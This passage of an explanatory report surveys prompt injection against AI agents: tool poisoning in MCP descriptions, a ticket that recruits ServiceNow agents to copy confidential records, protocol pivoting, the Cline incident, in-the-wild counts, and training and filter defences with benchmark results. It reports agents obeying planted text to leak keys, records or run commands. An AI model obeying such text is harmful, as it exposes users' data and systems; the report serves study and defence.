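In 2023, Rehberger used text from elsewhere to make ChatGPT search for flights with one company's plugin. Wang and colleagues believe theirs is the first documented confused-deputy attack on a commercial platform that hosts several apps, but Rehberger's has a stronger claim to be first. Wang and colleagues added an attack by the app itself. Rehberger's example involved planting text and waiting for a plugin to retrieve it, whereas a malicious app developer can write to the model directly through a feature that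 OpenAI supplies to every connected app.

The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI on March 9, 2026. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope for its bounty programme, which classed prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. The undocumented options still worked in May 2026. Disabling them would be simple but would not stop the basic attack. The researchers think the lasting remedy is to give each app its own isolated context.

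### Instructions in a tool's description

The tool description in the table above is an unusual route because it can affect the model before anyone has used the tool. Researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company, found that the operator of an MCP server could hide instructions in the tool descriptions the server supplies, an attack called tool poisoning.

*The Model Context Problem* (2026), an essay on the risks of MCP, gives the example of a calculator tool that looks harmless to the user. The description that the model reads also contains an order to open a file holding the user's private keys before each calculation and include its contents in the call. If the model obeys, it uses a separate tool to read the file, then calls the calculator with the keys among the arguments, which sends them to whoever runs the calculator. Both tools work as designed, and the file-reading tool may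 come from an honest developer.

In the notation of Ying and colleagues, the attacker's text is now part of the system instructions:

$$I_{\text{sys}}^{\text{adv}} = I_{\text{sys}} \oplus \delta_{\text{desc}}.$$

A poisoned tool description is present whenever the application offers the tool to the model, whereas an injected email affects the conversation in which the model reads it. The description may also carry more authority. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's model received a tool's description twice, once in the list of tools and once in a separate message, and gave it the level of trust reserved for developers.

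A filter that looks for instructions doesn't help much here, because every good tool description contains some. A developer may have a legitimate reason to write that another tool should run first. The calculator's description is suspicious because it requests private keys, which arithmetic doesn't require. A person could see this at once, but most users never read the descriptions, and the program that fetches them has no way to check what a calculator needs.

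The MCPTox benchmark, published in August 2025, measured how often models follow poisoned descriptions. According to *The Model Context Problem*, the benchmark tested 20 agents built on different models, using 1,312 malicious test cases based on 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. The attacks succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on several models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. The highest rate was 72.8 percent, on o1-mini.

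More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, which the essay attributes to their skill at following instructions. That could be right, but the models it names, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and Phi-4, are odd examples because they were all small for their time. They are also several generations old. The only result for a recent model comes from Wang and colleagues, who confirmed that a description could influence GPT-5.5 Thinking but gave no rate. The technique has also been found outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security, a vendor, found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 percent of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious.

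### Agents that recruit each other

A company can avoid unknown apps by running only agents it installed itself, but those agents may still read text from people with very different permissions, and they may be able to call one another even if nobody planned for it.

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its AI platform, Now Assist, lets agents enlist each other when one can't finish a task alone. Aaron Costello, then chief of SaaS security research at AppOmni, found that an attacker could use a support ticket to exploit this feature (The Hacker News, November 2025).

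ServiceNow agents can find each other when three conditions hold, and at the time the default settings met all of them. The language model has to support the feature, which both of the available models did. The agents have to belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that were deployed to the same chat channel, so an administrator could create a team without realising it. Each agent also has to be "discoverable", which it became on publication. When an agent needed help, a component called the orchestrator searched the team for the most suitable agent.

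Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's standard agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets and categorised them. The other could read, create and update records. He then created a low-privilege account that could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He used it to submit a ticket whose description contained an instruction to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one. He added that an agent that couldn't do this could look for others that could.

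The attack took effect when the administrator asked for help with the new ticket. The categorising agent read the order but had no tool for changing records, so the system found the record-keeping agent, which copied the confidential text. That agent had access because Now Assist's agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, here the administrator. The attacker then opened his own ticket and read the copied text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

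The Gemini attacks @-mentioned the agent that they wanted to use. Costello's order named none, and it didn't have to, because finding the right agent was the orchestrator's job. All the attacker needed to supply was a goal. If agent $j$ has the set of tools $\mathcal{F}_j$, an order that reaches any member of the team can potentially use

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{reach}} = \bigcup_{j\, \in\, \text{team}} \mathcal{F}_j,$$

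subject to the permissions of whoever started the conversation. The categorising agent was harmless by itself. On a team with the record-keeping agent, and with an administrator at the keyboard, it gave a stranger's text a path to confidential records. In other tests, more complex orders led agents to send records out by email or to grant a user the administrator role.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello agreed that the behavior came from default settings, not a bug in the AI. They may disagree about whether those defaults were reasonable. Agents find each other automatically so that administrators don't have to design each workflow. But someone who publishes a ticket-sorting agent probably wouldn't expect it to let ticket writers use another agent that edits records.

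AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams, each with only the tools for one task, which shrinks the union in the formula. If the two agents had been on separate teams, the categorising agent could still have read and accepted the order, but its search for an agent to help would not have found the record editor. The company also advises requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send email, and notes that the attacks worked only where tools could run without approval.

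AppOmni's post doesn't include the number of attempts or the success rate. The company also has a commercial interest, because on November 19, 2025, it announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). However, ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so readers don't have to trust AppOmni to accept the central claim.

### Protocol pivoting

In a June 2026 draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin gives the name "Protocol Pivoting" to attacks that pass through several agents and then through the software behind their tools. He classes it as lateral movement, the security term for getting from one compromised system to others on the same network.

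The Russian technology site iXBT describes the sequence in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to each other through MCP"). An agent reads an injected instruction and hands it to a second agent as an ordinary task. The second agent might have refused the same request from an outsider, but it carries out the task because it comes from inside the organisation. In some versions, the task causes an MCP server to contact a system on the company's internal network.

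That last step relies on a well-known web flaw called server-side request forgery, in which a server accepts a web address from whoever calls it and fetches the page without checking where the address leads. If the server is inside a company's network, anyone who controls the address can use it to reach systems that outsiders can't connect to, such as an internal database. An MCP server gets the address from an agent, so an attacker who can influence the agent's arguments may not need direct access to the server.

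In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed this flaw after hearing from Mohiuddin: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Google's case is the best documented. Its MCP Toolbox for Databases didn't sufficiently restrict redirects or check the network address it was about to contact. Google's public advisory credits Mohiuddin and rates the flaw's severity at 8.0 out of 10. A sixth case, at the security company Rapid7, was rated 2.7.

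The JPMorgan case rests on Mohiuddin's own account. An MCP server in the bank's open-source repository had two tools that fetched documents. One compared each address with a list of approved sites, so somebody at JPMorgan had evidently understood the danger, but the other fetched whatever address it received. The bank had adapted the software from an AWS project, and the AWS version didn't fetch addresses supplied by the caller.

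Mohiuddin predicted in May that if the problem was structural, teams that shared no code or owner would make the same mistake. He regards the five repairs as confirmation. They show that the mistake is easy to make, and JPMorgan's case in particular suggests that developers introduce it independently. But he found all five while looking for this flaw, and Stanciuc doesn't report how many servers he examined. Web developers were also making this mistake long before MCP existed, so its recurrence may have more to do with software that fetches web addresses than with agents.

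The repairs are weaker evidence for the full chain, because each one closed a hole in a single server. A public advisory about an unchecked address doesn't show that an instruction ever passed from agent to agent to reach it. Two of the flaws were in software that Google and JPMorgan publish for others to use, so they are little evidence of how either company runs its own agents, although the news site Infobae writes that the affected organisations all use interconnected agents. Mohiuddin was more careful in his June draft. He had tried his automated scanner only on test servers built to contain the flaw, and he made no claim about how it would perform on real ones.

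Markus Vervier, a researcher at the security company X41 D-Sec, objects to treating protocol pivoting as a new class of attack. According to the iXBT article's summary, he considers it essentially a variety of prompt injection. He seems to be right about the part of the chain that involves agents, which closely resembles the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues described and the hijacks that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated in 2025. The rest of the chain is request forgery, which is also a known type of attack.

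A label for the combination could still be useful to a security team, because different people often look after the agents and the servers, and each group may assume that the other has checked the address. But the agents and the servers need different fixes. Infobae repeats the usual "zero trust" advice to treat every instruction between agents as though it came from outside. This is hard to apply to the agents, since an agent that treated every request from other agents as untrusted couldn't do any work for them, and it can't tell from a request's text which parts came from the user. It is much easier to apply to the server. Google's server now checks each address against lists of permitted and blocked ranges, and the wording of the injected text doesn't affect the result. However, an agent misled by injected text can still send the server any request that the lists allow.

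## How often does this happen outside research?

Researchers carried out almost every attack described so far, on their own accounts, devices and test servers. There is less evidence about real attackers, and it comes in three forms that are easy to confuse. Some studies count injected text on public web pages, which shows only that somebody wrote it. Others count malicious components in the registries where people download software, which shows that somebody published them but not that they harmed anyone. A few reports describe an incident with a victim.

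### Injected text on the public web

In April 2026, Google published a survey based on Common Crawl, an archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google first searched the archive for popular injection phrases. Most matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. Gemini then judged whether each passage fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results.

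Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners played pranks, such as telling an AI to change its tone, and others asked AI tools to add useful context to their summaries. Some promoted their own business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that streamed endless text. Google also found a small number of injections meant to steal data and several meant to delete the files on a user's machine. Most of these also looked like experiments or pranks, and few used the advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

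Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. The figure measures attempts, so it could rise even if no AI system followed the injected instructions.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. By this count, injections were still rare, although a phrase search will miss those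 with unusual wording.

Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. The table shows the main purposes, and some injections have more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Stop it reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override its instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
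| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Run a database or system command | 157 |
| Extract a system prompt or secrets | 13 |

None of the purposes is to start a second assistant. The closest are the 157 commands and some of the bot traps, which are instructions for an agent to contact an outside address. The agent would need a tool to do so.

Site operators themselves wrote roughly 81 percent of the Common Crawl injections, often to defend their content against scrapers. Comments and other user posts accounted for less than 2 percent. There is little sign of outsiders planting text on someone else's site, the way attackers put text into other people's calendars and ticket queues in the Gemini and ServiceNow attacks.

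The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 3.9 percent when the page arrived as plain text and 1.1 percent when it arrived as HTML, probably because the markup shows that the text is hidden. Raw server responses had the lowest rate, 0.2 percent, but about a quarter of those runs failed because the input was too long, so that figure isn't good evidence of resistance. In six runs the model warned about the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test didn't measure how often such text would trigger a tool call.

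Both surveys miss most social media and anything behind a login. A site can also hide an injection from the crawler by showing it only to AI agents. The most serious gap is that a web crawler can't read anyone's email, calendar or support tickets, where the text in many of the demonstrated attacks was planted.

Companies can sometimes examine material that a web crawler can't reach. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March its researchers found programs on its hosting service with hidden instructions aimed at the AI that screens such programs for threats. These were real attempts to influence a working system, but they were meant to fool a detector, not to invoke another assistant.

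### Malicious components in registries

An attacker can also publish a component and wait for people to install it. Ox Security, which sells security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The components came from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python, and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a task or use a service.

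The 22 percent of MCP servers in which Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning is a share of the servers it had already flagged. Let $F$ mean that Ox flagged a server and $I$ that the server contains such an attack. The share of all servers with an attack is

$$P(I) = P(I \mid F)\,P(F) + P(I \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F).$$

Ox found attacks in 22 percent of the servers it flagged. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many servers Ox flagged, so the share of all servers is unknown. If Ox had flagged one server in a hundred, the servers with attacks it found would be 0.22 percent of the total. The scanner may also have missed some attacks or flagged harmless servers. The same caution applies to Ox's figures for flagged skills, of which 26 percent contained injection or tool poisoning and 44 percent contained instructions for agents to send data out.

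Several other studies of skills do give a total. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports Koi Security's audit of ClawHub, a marketplace for the open-source assistant OpenClaw. The research papers *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026) use much larger samples. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) summarises a count by the antivirus company ESET.

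| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, in The Hacker News | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| ESET, in Help Net Security | almost 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.3% |

Koi found a far higher share of malicious skills because it examined one marketplace during a large campaign. ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old upload a skill, and 335 of the 341 malicious skills installed the same password stealer. In the larger samples, well under 1% of skills were malicious.

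Automatic flags can overstate how common the problem is. The scanner in *MalSkills* flagged 620 skills, and a manual review confirmed only 400 of them as malicious. Some vendors also count risky abilities, such as running code or changing data, but a useful component may need those abilities.

Growth figures can mislead in a similar way. Between March and May 2026, the number of malicious skills ESET counted rose from about 600 to over 3,000. But the number it scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1 percent to 0.3 percent. The larger count still matters to anyone choosing a skill, but it doesn't show that skills in general became more dangerous.

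Most of these skills also work differently from the attacks in the previous sections. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and describes most of them as ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting. In 86.3 percent of them, the skill claimed to need other software first, and the attack was delivered through that supposed requirement. In Koi's cases, the documentation included instructions for Mac users to paste a script into a terminal. An attacker who can persuade a person to do that doesn't need to redirect a model. *MalSkillBench* also found a few skills designed to rewrite an agent's identity and goals.

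TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million downloads. According to the security company Zenity Labs, attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. The number of victims could be much smaller than the number of downloads, because one person can download a skill many times and some downloads may have happened before the malicious code was added.

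### The Cline incident

A much better documented case involves Cline, an open-source coding tool. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up an automated job in which Claude read and sorted each new issue on the project's GitHub page. An issue is a bug report or request, and anyone with a GitHub account can open one. Claude could also run commands in that job, so an instruction in an issue's title could make it run a stranger's code.

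The sorting job couldn't publish software, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could plant files there to reach the release job and take its publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this privately on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't act until he published it on February 9, then removed the sorting job within half an hour. It also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

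On February 17, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool altered only by the addition of a script that installed OpenClaw. Cline replaced it about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), citing the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may differ.

The evidence that injected text started the incident is good but incomplete. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), confirms the flaw and the misuse of the token but doesn't state outright how the attacker got the token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the actor "reportedly exploited" the injection. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an analysis of the attacker's activity, is more definite, dating the theft to January 27 and attributing it to injected issue titles.

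Despite that analysis's title, the attack was an indirect prompt injection against a single agent with too much access, not cross-assistant invocation. Claude read the issue and ran the commands itself, and ordinary software carried out the remaining steps. The installation script put OpenClaw on people's machines, but no model chose to call it and the script gave it no task.

The harm also seems to have been small. Rizwan says that the altered package contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data, although developers got an AI agent they hadn't asked for. But Khan writes in *Clinejection* that the flaw would have let an attacker send malware to millions of developers. The same attacker also broke into a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and according to the analysis, the evidence is more consistent with a research demonstration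 than a malicious campaign. If so, this incident was only partly "outside research", though Cline's users had not agreed to take part.

### Other cases that vendors call incidents

Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) repeats a list of "real incidents" from Noma Security, another vendor. Four of them involve injected instructions, and the table compares those four with Cline.

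| Case | Source of the injected text | Reported harm | Second assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Title of a GitHub issue | Unwanted software, about 4,000 downloads | No |
| Amazon Q, a coding assistant | A code change submitted on GitHub | A hijacked extension; no deleted files mentioned | None mentioned |
| ContextCrush | A library of programming documentation | No victim named | Arguably: text from the library makes the agent post files to GitHub |
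| ForcedLeak | A web form that feeds Salesforce's customer records | No victim named | None mentioned |
| DockerDash | The description of a software image | No victim named | None mentioned |

The last three entries describe how an attack works and what it could steal, but they don't identify any victims, so they are weak evidence of actual harm. In the Amazon case, an outsider did insert into the extension an instruction to wipe files and cloud resources, but the summary doesn't show that the instruction succeeded.

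This leaves no case in the table where injected text is known to have crossed from one assistant to another and harmed someone. The table is far from complete, so such a case may well exist, but the researchers and companies behind the larger demonstrations haven't cited one either. Google said in 2025 that malicious hackers had not exploited the Gemini flaws, and Choi's team found no public report of anyone using its data injections.

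### What under-reporting could hide

Cline's altered package was easy to notice because it was public. The security company StepSecurity detected it 14 minutes after publication, judging by the times in the AI Incident Database. Outsiders cannot monitor a private mailbox in the same way. If an invitation makes an assistant forward a document, the email service records only a valid request from an authorised app.

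An investigator who finds the unwanted action may still not find its cause. Noma points out that a company can see when an agent loads a skill but not how the skill's text affects the model's next decision. Help Net Security writes that linking a deleted file to one instruction then "comes down to guesswork". The same problem arises when several apps share one context with no record of where each piece of text came from. A victim might reasonably report the incident as a bug, a model error or a stolen password, and each would be counted in different statistics.

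A search of public advisories will also undercount this kind of attack, because a flaw may never get an advisory if the company doesn't classify it as a vulnerability. Neither OpenAI nor ServiceNow treated the attacks described earlier as flaws in its platform.

None of this means that many hidden attacks exist. Attackers may have had little reason to use cross-assistant invocation while simpler methods worked, and the malicious skills show that many attackers could still rely on a fake installation step. Google expects injection attacks to become more common as agents gain more abilities and automation makes attacks cheaper. The forecast is reasonable, but the 32 percent rise is weak evidence for it.

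## Can models and filters learn to ignore injected commands?

Developers train models to treat some text as material to read, never as instructions, and they put filters in front of the models to look for injected commands. Both methods have improved a great deal. On a test that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, Claude Opus 5 obeyed an injected command on only 0.2 percent of first attempts. Whether that is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try and whether they can study the defence.

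### Training a priority order

Ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output, has no effect until a model learns the ranking. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace described a way to teach it, which they called the instruction hierarchy. They trained a model on conversations in which a lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The correct answer was the one the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. In the notation of Ying and colleagues, training for an injection $\delta$ in retrieved content pushes the model towards

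$$\mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}},\ I_u,\ H,\ C \oplus \delta) = \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}},\ I_u,\ H,\ C).$$

The training data must also include lower-ranked instructions that the model should follow, such as a customer's request that a shop's chatbot answer in Spanish. Otherwise the model would learn to ignore its users.

A fixed set of examples mostly teaches a model to resist the attacks in that set, so developers now use adversarial training. A second model invents injections, the developer trains the main model to resist the ones that worked, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this method and calls the attacking model GPT-Red. In idealised form, the developer is solving

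$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\theta}(x \oplus \delta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an ordinary task, and $L_\theta$ for a penalty that is high when the model acts on the injection. $\Delta$ is the set of injections that the attacking model can find. A model can resist everything in $\Delta$ and still obey an injection outside it, so the method is only as good as the attacker used in training.

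The hierarchy also requires the model to recognise which role a piece of text belongs to, so role confusion can undermine the hierarchy even if the model has learned the ranking well.

### Reserving a field for data

Two academic defences from 2025 tried to give language models something like a parameterised query. In StruQ, by Sizhe Chen, Julien Piet and colleagues, the application puts the instruction and the data in separate fields behind reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that had an extra instruction in the data field and a correct response that answered only the genuine instruction.

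SecAlign, from an overlapping group, also showed the model what to avoid. Each training example pairs an input $x$ that contains an injection with two responses: $y_w$, which does what the user asked, and $y_l$, which obeys the injection. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

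Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one, whereas StruQ's training only raises the probability of the good response.

Neither method gives the guarantee that a real parameterised query does, because both still rely on training. Microsoft uses a related technique, spotlighting, to set untrusted inputs apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

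### Scanning the text first

An injection classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text and estimates the probability that it contains an injected command. The application blocks or removes text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, which usually far outnumber attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every real injection, even if it missed none.

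Attackers change their wording, so a filter also needs regular retraining. Gavish writes that Google catalogues new attacks found by staff, automated tools and outside researchers or described in public reports. Google then generates variants of each attack, retrains its classifiers on some of them and tests the classifiers on the rest. Because the test variants are based on attacks Google already knows, a good score is weaker evidence that the classifiers will catch a new kind of attack.

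The best argument for filters is that an attack must also get past the model. If a filter misses 5 percent of injections and the model follows 2 percent of those that reach it, only 0.1 percent succeed, provided the two failures are unrelated. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of a browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. The lower figure reflects all the safeguards together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a filter.

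However, the two failures are often related. Injected text that resembles normal content enough to pass the filter may also go unrecognized by the model. The forged emails and comments that Choi and colleagues wrote are an extreme case, since the filter flagged none of them.

### What recent system cards report

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests. It gives a "defender success rate", the share of queries in which the model resisted the attack. For indirect injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, the rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. For direct attempts to override system or developer instructions, the rate was 99.99 percent. OpenAI had trained Astra with the same GPT-Red approach that supplied these tests, so the results may overstate the model's resistance. OpenAI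 says that half the prompts in its jailbreak tests came from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't say this about the injection tests.

The card also includes an outside test by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. The 1,810 attacks in the test come from contests held earlier in 2026 and cover coding, computer use and other tools. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. For each scenario, Gray Swan estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, then averages across scenarios.

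Anthropic also used a Gray Swan benchmark for its Claude models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results from the Opus 5 card of July 2026.

| Model | Card | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | 5.9% |
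| Muse Spark (Meta) | Opus 5 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Astra | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is 20.0 percent in Anthropic's card and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's, so the two companies evidently didn't run quite the same test. The attacks or the model's settings may have differed. Opus 5's 2.0 percent therefore can't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5 percent. Comparisons within one card are safer, and each card shows a large improvement over its developer's previous model.

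The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, but that is too few to rule out a small failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, the result would still be compatible with failure in up to about 2.3 percent of such scenarios, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That limit may not hold against attackers, who don't choose scenarios at random.

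Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it reports. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Google has published less information that outsiders can use. Gavish writes that training has made Gemini much better at ignoring injected instructions and has lowered the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures. VentureBeat found no absolute rates in the Gemini 3 card either. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (May 2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date, which compares it only with Google's earlier models.

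One of OpenAI's tests comes close to cross-assistant invocation. An agent working on a browsing task finds a simulated message board with posts that encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged with it in 27 percent and took none of the harmful actions. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests, including this one, doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

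### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks measures how well a model resists attacks people have already tried. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker studies how the defence works, observes what fails and revises the attack. This is normal practice in other areas of computer security, where testers assume that an attacker will eventually learn how a system works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the best-known adaptive evaluation of these defences, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used automated and human attackers to test 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. Attack success rates were above 90 percent for most of them.

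This is strong evidence that a defence shouldn't be trusted just because it blocks the attacks in a standard benchmark. It is weaker evidence about how often a stranger's email will succeed, because the researchers could try repeatedly and see the results, while an attacker who sends one email may never learn what the assistant did with it. But an attacker can often open an account with the same product and practise on it, much as SafeBreach's researcher did with Gemini. The 12 defences also predate the models in the system cards above, and the study doesn't show how well those models would resist the same effort.

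*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), a newer assessment, gives a more mixed picture. The researchers tested two automated ways of producing injections. The first adjusts a string of characters step by step and needs access to the target model's weights. The second has a language model write an injection, observe the target's response and try again. The targets were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and GPT-5, all without added defences. The researchers used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. They generated each injection four times and ran each version six times.

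The method that used a language model did better, although it had no access to the weights. Its best injections succeeded in 45.2 percent of runs on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1 percent for the other method. On GPT-5, its highest success rate was 4.7 percent. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details instead of acting, which stopped attacks that depended on the agent continuing without user input.

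The assessment found other limits on automated attackers. Character strings developed on Qwen3-4B kept much of their effectiveness on larger Qwen models, where they succeeded in 22 to 36 percent of runs. They succeeded in 7.7 percent of runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and under 2 percent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker therefore can't assume that a string developed on a free model will work on another company's product. Language models also sometimes refused to write injections, and in a few cases they wrote injections that included a warning not to trust them.

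Some of these limits may not last. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker, the success rate of general-purpose injections against GPT-5 rose from 0.4 to 4.7 percent. A better model may be harder to attack, but it can also write better attacks. The injections that worked on GPT-5 also differed from those that worked on Qwen. Against GPT-5, blunt orders to override the user's request mostly failed, while text that seemed part of the task sometimes succeeded. A filter would have much more trouble detecting text that reads like an ordinary document than detecting blunt orders.

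Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that 80 combinations may not represent the whole benchmark. The model they used to score attempts was also unreliable. On Qwen3-4B, only about half of the attacks it marked as successful had worked, which probably misdirected the search. A better scorer could find stronger attacks, so their attack success rates are closer to a minimum than a maximum. GPT-5 is several generations old, and the study has no results for Astra or Opus 5.

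### What a small success rate means over many attempts

Anthropic has reported a 1 percent success rate against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, according to PYMNTS. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

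With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.634$, or about 63 percent. To keep that chance to 1 percent over 100 attempts, $p$ would have to be about 0.0001, or 0.01 percent.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Readers can check the formula against several published tests that give success rates for both a single attempt and many. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6, without added safeguards, come from VentureBeat.

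| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

(That Opus 4.5 also reached 63 percent after 100 attempts is a coincidence, since its single-attempt rate was much higher than 1 percent.)

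The formula predicts too many successes in every row, probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others and the single-attempt rate is an average over all of them. Suppose that attacks succeed 2 percent of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1 percent, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts will produce a success in about 63 percent of scenarios. The actual figure would be about 43 percent, because extra attempts don't help in scenarios where the attack can't work.

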